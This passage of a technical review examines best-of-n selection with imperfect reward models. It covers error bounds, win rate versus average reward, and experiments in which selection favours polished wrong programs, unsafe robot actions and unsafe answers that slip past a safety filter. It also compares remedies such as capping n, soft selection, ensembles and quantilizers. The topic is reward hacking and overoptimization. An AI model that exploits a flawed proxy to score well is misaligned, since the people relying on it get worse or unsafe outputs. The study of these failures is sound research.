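Sriraman and Block object that squared error depends on the proxy's scale, which matters a great deal for this bound. Suppose the proxy that ranks a worthless 1% of outputs at the top has a score equal to the quantile u. Then ε is about 0.1, and ε√n reaches 1, the whole range of the true reward, at n = 100. Multiplying the scores by ten raises ε to about 5.2, which makes the bound useless even at n = 1.

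We can fix this problem for best-of-n because it depends only on how the proxy ranks answers. The bound holds for every strictly increasing rescaling of the proxy that stays within the allowed range, so we can use the one with the smallest squared error. This doesn't work for pessimism, because rescaling the scores changes its output. In the three-answer example, doubling the scores without changing β raises the top answer's share from 83% to 100%.

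The pairwise error, which Sriraman and Block use instead, avoids this dependence, but it counts a swap between two nearly identical outputs as heavily as a swap between a good output and a terrible one. Suppose half of the outputs are excellent, the other half are poor and nearly equal in quality, and the proxy's errors are tiny but larger than the differences among the poor outputs. Then the squared error can be as small as we like, while the pairwise error stays at 1/16 or more.

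### The bound on win rate

To bound best-of-n's shortfall in win rate, Sriraman and Block first cap the target policy so that no output is more than M times as likely under it as under the base model. The cap moves some of the target's probability to other outputs, and they call this amount the excess. A rule that accepts or rejects candidates one at a time could approximate the capped target with an error of at most ½·exp(−n/M). Best-of-n wins at least as often, judged by the proxy, as any other way of choosing from the same candidates.

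It remains to replace wins under the proxy with true wins. If a policy makes no output more than n times as likely, its two win rates differ by at most n times the pairwise error e. This covers best-of-n, and the same argument with M in place of n covers the capped target. The total shortfall is therefore at most

(M + n)·e + excess + ½·exp(−n/M)

Suppose the target returns only the truly best 1% of outputs, which gives it a win rate of 0.995, and the proxy misorders one pair in 10,000. With M = 100, there is no excess.

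| n | Possible loss from misordered pairs | Possible loss from too few draws | Bound on the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.015 | 0.303 | 0.318 |
| 390 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.059 |
| 5,000 | 0.510 | 0.000 | 0.510 |

At n = 5,000, the bound no longer guarantees that best-of-n beats the base model, which has a shortfall of 0.495. Setting M to n/log(1/e) gives the published form of the bound, whose two terms are n·e·log(1/e) and the excess at that M.

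Apart from the logarithm, no selection rule has a better guarantee. Sriraman and Block prove this with a proxy that scores all outputs equally and a small hidden set of good outputs with total base probability e. Under any rule, outputs that make up at least half of the base model's probability become at most twice as likely. If the good outputs are among these, the rule returns one with probability at most 2e, while a target could return one with probability M·e.

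This optimality is worst-case, so another rule can still do better with a particular reward model. It also holds only when n is chosen well. With the worthless 1% ranked at the top, the true win rate is 0.82 for best-of-10 but 0.005 for best-of-1,000. Overoptimization therefore remains a problem even in an analysis that uses only order.

The conclusion is also weaker when the opponent isn't the base model. Public leaderboards often compare answers with those of a strong model such as GPT-4. If that model is up to L times as likely as the base model to write a given answer, the error term in the bound grows by a factor of L, and L could be enormous for long answers.

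### Choosing at random from the top scores

Sriraman and Block's remedy is to return a random output from the top 1/M of the base model's outputs, ranked by proxy reward. They derive it by maximising the average proxy reward minus a penalty for making outputs more than M times as likely as they are under the base model. This objective uses the sizes of the rewards, but if the penalty is large enough, its solution depends only on their order. In practice, a developer draws n outputs and picks one at random from the n/M, rounded up, with the highest rewards.

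The win-rate bound then has an error term of about M·e, which does not grow with n, and more draws only reduce a term of about 1/n. With M = 10 and n = 10, the rule is ordinary best-of-10, with a proxy win rate of 0.909. With 1,000 draws, it picks from the top 100, and the win rate is 0.950. Rounding matters for small n, since an eleventh draw would mean choosing between the top two, which lowers the win rate to 0.875. It is therefore better to make n a multiple of M.

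Suppose we clip scores at the 90th percentile and break ties at random. When n is large, best-of-n then amounts to choosing at random from the top 10%, because at least one candidate almost certainly reaches the cap. For a single batch with distinct scores, the two are exactly equivalent if we clip at the batch's own cut-off, such as the tenth-highest score of 100.

Because clipping creates ties, it can help where a strictly increasing rescaling cannot. It discards the proxy's order among the top outputs.

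With the worthless 1%, clipping at the 90th percentile gives an average true reward that approaches 0.85 as n grows, while plain best-of-n peaks at 0.81 and then falls to 0. The table shows other cut-offs, and how much clipping lowers the average true reward when the proxy is perfect and the true reward equals u throughout.

| Share of outputs tied at the top (1/M) | True reward for large n, worthless top 1% | True reward for large n, perfect proxy |
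|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 1/7 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 1/10 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 1/20 | 0.78 | 0.975 |
| 1/50 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 1/100 | 0.00 | 0.995 |

So the developer still has to choose M, and a poor choice of M can be as bad as a poor choice of n. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual method where a decline at large n is not a concern.

Two papers from 2026 address how to choose n. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* uses data to estimate the value of each n on a list. A cautious version picks the n with the largest lower confidence bound on its improvement over the base model, and falls back to n = 1 if the data don't support any improvement. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* uses only the scores to estimate the risk of drawing too many answers. This requires assumptions about how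 the scores of correct and incorrect answers are distributed, and the method is meant for cases where the scores separate the two groups.

### Where pessimism follows the wrong gap

Sriraman and Block also proved that pessimism's shortfall in win rate can be much larger than the top-1/M rule's, even with the best β. Their proof uses three kinds of output, and we can illustrate it with numbers.

| Output | Share of base model | Proxy score | True reward |
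|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good | 9.9% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spurious | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |

Choosing at random from the top 10% returns a spurious output 1% of the time and has a true win rate of 0.941. Pessimism gives the spurious output ten times the weight of a good one because the spurious output's score is ten times as high. At the best β, pessimism returns a spurious output 9.2% of the time and has a win rate of 0.863. Best-of-n reaches a win rate of 0.906 when n is about 38.

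If we raise the good outputs' score from 0.1 to 0.9, the order stays the same, but pessimism's win rate rises to 0.940. Its lower win rate before was therefore due to the gaps between the scores. The example does not contradict Huang and colleagues, because their guarantee requires a small squared error. Here ε is 0.55, so the guarantee is almost empty.

### What win rate leaves out

Suppose the base model's answers have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. Policy A returns an answer worth 1 in 99% of cases and one worth −1,000 in the other 1%. Policy B always returns an answer worth 0.9. A wins 99% of comparisons against the base model and B wins 90%, but A's average true reward is −9.01 and B's is 0.9. If A's bad answers were worth −1 instead, its average would be 0.98 but its win rate would still be 99%, because a loss counts the same however bad the answer is.

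The lower bound against best-of-n relies on a similar difference. Sriraman and Block explain that the earlier proof gives a high true reward to a few rare outputs, which can dominate an average but hardly affect a win rate. They also prove that a small pairwise error does not limit the loss of average true reward when rewards have no upper limit. The proof makes this loss large by multiplying all the true rewards by a large constant, so the loss can stay small as a share of what a good answer is worth.

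Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give the strongest argument for win rate. They impose two conditions on any evaluation of a model that uses only preference data. For a single pair of outputs, the evaluation must rise with the probability that annotators prefer the model's output. It must also weight each comparison by how often it occurs. They prove that only forms of win rate meet both conditions, where a form of win rate is the average of some strictly increasing function of the preference probability. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, average reward is one of these forms, up to a constant.

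But preference probabilities measure how consistently people choose, which can differ from how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone would prefer a correct medical answer both to the same answer with a spelling mistake and to one that recommends a lethal dose, so the two probabilities may be almost equal.

When users disagree, win rate can also favour the answer with the lower average value. Suppose 60% of users value answer X at 0.6 and answer Y at 0.5, while the other 40% value X at 0 and Y at 1. If users never err, X wins 60% of comparisons, although its average value is 0.36 and Y's is 0.70. Occasional errors reveal something about how strong preferences are, because users with a weak preference err more often. In the model that Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang analyse in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), X wins only 38% of comparisons if users would pick the best possible answer over the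 worst 99.3% of the time.

Even so, comparisons from a varied population cannot always identify the answer with the highest average value. Gölz and colleagues prove that, at that error rate and with one comparison from each user, every method has a worst case in which the best achievable average is about 2.5 times what the method achieves. The method with the best guarantee looks for a policy that no rival within the same KL limit can beat more than half the time. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores and maximising their average can do far worse. So a developer who cares about average value may still do better by optimising wins against the strongest rival rather than a fixed base model.

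Average reward is the better standard when the reward has a natural unit, such as money lost or the share of tests passed. For answers that are either right or wrong, the two standards agree, since raising accuracy by ten percentage points always raises win rate by five. For conversation or creative writing, where developers have only comparisons, win rate is easier to defend.

Catastrophes are the hardest case, because the size of the loss matters most and comparisons reveal little about it. An evaluation based on order could still detect them. *Quantile Maximization*, a paper in decision theory, describes people who judge an action by a chosen quantile of its possible outcomes. Policy A is clearly worse than B at the 0.5th percentile of outcomes, and remains so under any strictly increasing rescaling. But this standard doesn't determine how much ordinary quality is worth giving up to avoid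 a rare disaster.

Limiting how much more likely any output can become also limits the average harm, whatever its size. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) built on this idea with "quantilizers", which choose at random from a top fraction of the options. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Choosing at random from the top 10% can cause at most ten times the base model's average harm, and best-of-64 at most 64 times. For the top-10% rule to behave like policy A, the base model would have to give catastrophic answers at least once in 1,000 times, or once in 6,400 for best-of-64. A developer can check the base model for failures that common without trusting the reward model.

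## Best-of-n with current reward models, and the remedies tried on it

Theory describes the kind of ranking that makes best-of-n fail, but not how often real reward models produce such a ranking. Published tests suggest that most don't for n up to a few dozen, although some fail badly.

### Sixty-five pairings of a task with a reward model

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui and colleagues used a public dataset with 32 answers to each prompt, written by four language models. It covers five tasks: mathematics, difficult science questions, general knowledge, Python programming and following precise instructions. They paired each task with each of 13 learned reward models, giving 65 pairings.

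For each pairing, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers with that of all 32. The top four were less accurate than average in only six pairings, all in programming. As a check, they also tried a crude rule that favours wordy answers. It failed on all five tasks, so the test can detect a bad ranking.

| Reward model (programming task) | Share of pairs in the right order | Best n | Accuracy lost from the best n to n = 32 |
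|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 0.043 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 0.165 |

Only Eurus shows a statistically clear rise and fall. For the last four models, a random answer was better than any amount of selection.

These six order pairs about as well as a coin flip, or worse, unlike the earlier example of a proxy that orders 98% of pairs correctly and fails only at the very top. Overall accuracy on pairs was about as good as the accuracy of the top four at predicting where a smaller n would help, so an ordinary ranking test would have detected most of the problems in this dataset.

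The highest-scoring wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often had valid syntax, a description of the function and explanatory text around the code. They less often included examples or tests.

The result also depended on which language model wrote the programs. Eurus's top four programs were 13.0 percentage points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, and 12.7 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five reward models also did better than average on programs from some language models and worse on programs from others. A value of n that is safe with one base model may therefore be harmful with another.

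All 13 reward models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Results from pools of 32 answers also can't rule out a decline at larger n. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to a kind of worthless answer that the base model writes once in 10,000 tries. Best-of-32 would return such an answer 0.3% of the time, and best-of-10,000 would return one 63% of the time. With about 512 prompts per task and 32 answers per prompt, only one or two of these answers would appear in each task's data.

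### Changing only the reward model's input

Gui and colleagues also generated 256 answers to each of the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500. They kept the answers fixed and changed only the reward model's input text. The table shows the results for Tulu-3 8B.

| Input to the reward model | Share of pairs in the right order | Accuracy of the top 1%, relative to average | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 256 |
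|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +0.054 | 64 | 0.005 |
| Answer alone | 58.1% | −0.031 | 4 | 0.060 |
| Answer, with a placeholder for the question | 69.8% | +0.049 | 96 | 0.008 |
| Answer, with a question from another problem | 61.3% | +0.023 | 16 | 0.010 |

Only the loss in the second row is too large to be due to chance. The missing question can't fully explain it, because replacing the question with a placeholder did much less damage. When the researchers supplied the answer alone, they also presented it as the user's message instead of the assistant's reply, and this change of role may have mattered more.

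The failure was specific to this reward model and task. With a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model that was given only the answers, accuracy was still highest at n = 256. Across four reward models, two sets of mathematics problems and two input formats (question and answer, or answer alone), accuracy clearly declined in only one of the 16 combinations, which used the Tulu model.

### A larger decline on school mathematics

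Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found a much larger decline on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They sampled up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B and selected one with a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. Accuracy also fell with two small Skywork reward models from 2025.

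Gui and colleagues tested one of those Skywork models on GSM8K with answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy peaked at n = 12 and was 0.7 percentage points lower at n = 256, a difference that could be chance. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different base models and ranges of n, but they show that a reward model's results in one setting are a poor guide to its results in another.

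Some of the decline Yu and colleagues measured may come from formatting. Their prompt asked for the final number after a special marker. In one example, the reward model scored a long, wrong answer above 99.8% of the others. The answer halved the wrong person's pile of laundry and left out the marker. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%, so low that many answers probably failed on format as well as on reasoning.

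### Choosing actions for a robot

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied best-of-n to a simulated robot arm. Every five control steps, a neural network proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A second simulator, the verifier, predicted the outcome of each proposal and scored it half on safety and half on progress with the task. The researchers gave the verifier one of three faults: it misjudged the positions of objects by about 10 cm, simulated an arm that responded too weakly, or simulated one that responded too strongly.

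Across all 60 test cases and three faults, more candidates still helped slightly. Raising n from 1 to 75 increased the share of attempts that finished the task safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a faultless verifier. The faults mainly reduced the gain in safety. Safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% of attempts, whereas a faultless verifier would have cut them to 4.5%.

Results did get worse on some groups of tasks as n increased. On the hardest tasks near human hands, with an over-responsive simulated arm, safe completions fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Because the researchers picked these groups after seeing the results, the declines show what can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

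A count of individual decisions gives better evidence. For the position errors, Khattar and colleagues took saved sets of 75 candidates and applied a stricter rule, which discards every action the verifier predicts is unsafe and then picks the one with the most progress. This rule picked an unsafe action 95 times when choosing from the first five candidates and 161 times when choosing from all 75. Part of this rise may come from 268 decisions missing from the first count because none of the five candidates looked safe to the verifier. But unnoticed violations also roughly tripled under each of the other two faults, where no decisions were missing for this reason. The verifier predicted no violation in any of these cases, so a filter based on its predictions could not have caught them.

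### Selection behind a safety filter

A similar problem arises when a developer uses one model to reject unsafe answers and another to rank the rest. The top-ranked answer may be an unsafe one that the filter missed.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, tested this with 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. For each prompt, they drew 256 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, filtered them with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and used a third model to judge whether the returned answers were unsafe. With a reward model called Beaver, the share of unsafe answers rose from 9.1% at n = 1 to 13.4% at n = 256. With the same candidates and filter but a newer Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8%.

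Sometimes the filter accepts no safe answer, which forces an unsafe choice. At n = 256, this accounted for 1.6 percentage points with either reward model. The rest, 11.7 points with Beaver and 5.3 with Skywork, came from unsafe answers that outscored every safe one. The difference between the two reward models therefore came entirely from how they ordered the accepted answers.

Wachi and colleagues also proved that a filter with a very low average error can still fail in this way. If 1% of the base model's answers are unsafe but pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, best-of-n returns one of them at least 63% of the time at n = 100 and 99% at n = 500.

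### What a remedy has to add

No strictly increasing rescaling of the reward can fix these failures, so a remedy must either add information that the reward ranking lacks, such as true labels or a second model's scores, or select less strongly.

| Remedy | What it adds or changes | Same result after any strictly increasing rescaling? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on n | True labels for some prompts | Yes |
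| Soft selection by rank | Weaker selection, with true labels to set its strength | Yes |
| HedgeTune | True labels for some answers | Yes |
| Soft best-of-n with a temperature | Weaker selection | No |
| Ensemble of reward models | Scores from other reward models | Not in general |
| Penalty for unusual answers | Distance from typical answers | No |
| Weighted sum of task and safety scores | A second score, sometimes with true labels to set the weights | No |

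### Remedies that use only ranks

Gui and colleagues tested a cap on n by splitting each task's prompts in half. If the top four answers did worse than average on one half, they found the n between 1 and 32 that worked best there and used it on the other half. Otherwise they kept n = 32. They then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

On the six failing pairings, the cap raised accuracy over best-of-32 by an average of 0.0924, close to the 0.093 gained by using the best n for each pairing. But the best n was 1 for four of the six, so for those four the cap amounts to no longer using the reward model. Over all 65 pairings, the cap's average gain was 0.0085.

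Their other method, soft selection by rank, replaces each score with its quantile u among the 32 candidates and returns an answer with probability proportional to exp(λu). These weights give the highest win rate under the proxy for a given KL divergence. With λ = 0 the choice is random. The top-scoring answer is chosen about 12% of the time with λ = 4 and about 86% with λ = 64. Gui and colleagues again chose λ on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. The average gain on the six failing pairings was 0.0916, almost the same as for the cap. Over all 65 pairings it was 0.0068, which could be chance.

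Both methods can ignore a bad ranking, but neither can reverse it. Starling ranked only 38.7% of pairs correctly, so choosing the lower-scoring of two programs would probably have been better than choosing at random.

HedgeTune, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, also starts by replacing scores with quantiles. It needs a sample of answers with known true rewards, from which it estimates the calibration curve Q(u). For best-of-n, it then solves

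∫ Q(u) · (1 + n·log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

where u runs from 0 to 1. The left side is the rate at which the expected true reward changes with n, so it is zero at a peak. In the earlier example with a worthless top 1%, the solution is n = 9.49. HedgeTune rounds this to 9, which is one of the two best values.

If the expected true reward changes direction more than once as n grows, as in the earlier counterexample, the solution might be a minimum or the lower of two peaks. A developer can avoid this by computing the expected true reward at many values of n and choosing the n that gives the highest value.

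HedgeTune can also set the strength of soft selection. Rescaling the scores still has no effect, as long as the developer applies the soft rule to quantiles too. Besides the simulated mismatch that gave a gain of about 10%, Khalaf and colleagues tested small trained reward models on 800 prompts, with 12,600 answers per prompt. Well-chosen settings kept the true reward at its peak. When a reward model disagreed with the true reward throughout, choosing at random worked best.

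All three methods need true labels, which are easy to get for programs with tests but not for conversation. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger language model or a more expensive reward model as the judge. A setting chosen this way would protect against errors the judge detects, but not against those it shares with the reward model.

### Soft selection on the scores themselves

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and returns one with probability proportional to exp(βr), where r is its proxy score. Setting β to 0 gives a random answer, and a very large β gives ordinary best-of-n. If all scores lie between 0 and R, the KL divergence from the base model is at most

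log( n / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−βR)) )

This limit never exceeds βR, so a small β restricts how far selection can move the outputs, however large n is. But the limit depends on the units of the scores. With n = 64 and βR = 1, it is 0.97 nats, and doubling every score raises it to 1.90 nats.

Aminian and colleagues also derived upper bounds on the true reward lost with ordinary and soft best-of-n. When the reward model has errors, the bound can be lower for soft best-of-n. That is a better guarantee, but it doesn't prove that the actual loss is smaller.

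They tested the method on adversarial questions, using a small OLMo model to write the answers and a language model to judge them. With a Beaver reward model, best-of-n's answers got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline. They conclude that soft selection helps most when the reward model is poor.

In the robot study, soft selection from 75 candidates gave modest improvements. The researchers divided the scores by their typical spread so that a given value of β would have roughly the same effect for each of the verifier's faults.

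| Fault in the verifier | β | Safe completions, best-of-75 → soft | Violations, best-of-75 → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Errors in object positions | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

Each percentage comes from 600 attempts, so a difference of four points in safe completions could easily be chance. The results also use the most favourable of the four values of β tested, and the researchers did not check them on new attempts.

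Wachi and colleagues tried a pessimistic rule like the one Huang and colleagues proposed, applied to the answers that passed the safety filter. With Beaver, it kept the share of unsafe answers closer to what a random choice among the accepted answers would give. With Skywork, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time at n = 256, compared with 6.8% for best-of-n. Because softer selection follows the ranking less closely, it limits the harm from a bad ranking but also loses some of the benefit of a good one, such as Skywork's, which tended to put safe answers first.

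### Combining several reward models

An ensemble checks one reward model against others. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data, varying the random starting values and the order of examples. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest of the five, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. If one model wrongly gives an answer a very high score, taking the lowest score discards it, and the variance penalty reduces the combined score because the five scores differ.

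With consistent training labels, all three methods raised the true reward at n = 12,500 by up to about 30% over the typical single model. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, the gain was up to about 75%. Some of this larger gain arises because the single models had already declined at such a large n, and using a smaller n would also have avoided some of that loss. The plain average still overoptimized with the flipped labels, but the other two methods showed no decline up to n = 12,500.

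The three methods depend on the scale of the scores to different degrees. Suppose two reward models give answer A scores of 0 and 4, and both give answer B 2.5. B has the higher average, 2.5 against 2. If we exponentiate all the scores, A's average becomes 27.8 and B's 12.2, so A wins. B has the higher minimum either way, because applying the same increasing transformation to every model's scores preserves the ranking by minimum. Rescaling only one model's scores can change that ranking. Averaging the models' quantiles instead of their scores would restore full invariance, but it would no longer show how large a disagreement is.

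All the members of an ensemble can share an error. Coste and colleagues trained all five models from the same starting network on the same comparisons, so disagreement between the models reveals errors that vary with the random starting values, but not errors that come from the data.

### Penalties for unusual answers

Yu and colleagues use a second network to detect answers unlike those the base model normally writes. They train it to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. Its predictions should be accurate on familiar answers and poor on strange ones, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the reward score. Training it requires prompts and sampled answers but no correctness labels.

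The table shows accuracy at the best n and at n = 512. The second network learned only from GSM8K problems.

| How answers are chosen | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Lowest penalty, ignoring the reward | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

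The penalty nearly removed the decline on GSM8K. But choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model worked almost as well there and better on the other two datasets, so the reward model added little to the combination and often made it worse. Typical answers tend to follow the required format, which may account for part of the gain.

Accuracy at n = 512 was 81.0% when the second network learned to predict the reward model's representation, but at most 74.9% when it learned to reproduce the outputs of a random network. Larger networks that predicted the representation more accurately selected slightly worse answers. Yu and colleagues explain that such a network also predicts the representations of strange answers well, so its error no longer distinguishes them from ordinary ones.

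This remedy depends on the sizes of the rewards, because an answer wins only if its lead in reward exceeds its extra penalty. Yu and colleagues standardise both the reward and the penalty, so only a nonlinear rescaling can change which answer wins. The penalty also can't distinguish a strange answer that exploits the reward model from an unusually good one.

### Reweighting task and safety scores

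For the robot, Khattar and colleagues also changed the weights of safety and task progress in the total score. They re-scored saved candidates in a faultless simulator and chose the weights that gave the best results there. This helps if the verifier's faults distort one part of the score more than the other.

In the group of tasks near human hands where best-of-n had declined, the new weights gave 43 safe completions out of 50 at n = 75, compared with 34 for soft selection with equal weights. Results elsewhere were mixed. On 57 cases not used to set the weights, safe completions rose from 52.3% to 53.9% with the over-responsive arm but fell from 54.2% to 48.8% with the under-responsive one. When object positions contained errors, the fitted weight on safety was zero, presumably because the verifier's predictions of contact were too unreliable. Safe completions then rose from 45.5% to 47.7%,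 but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%.
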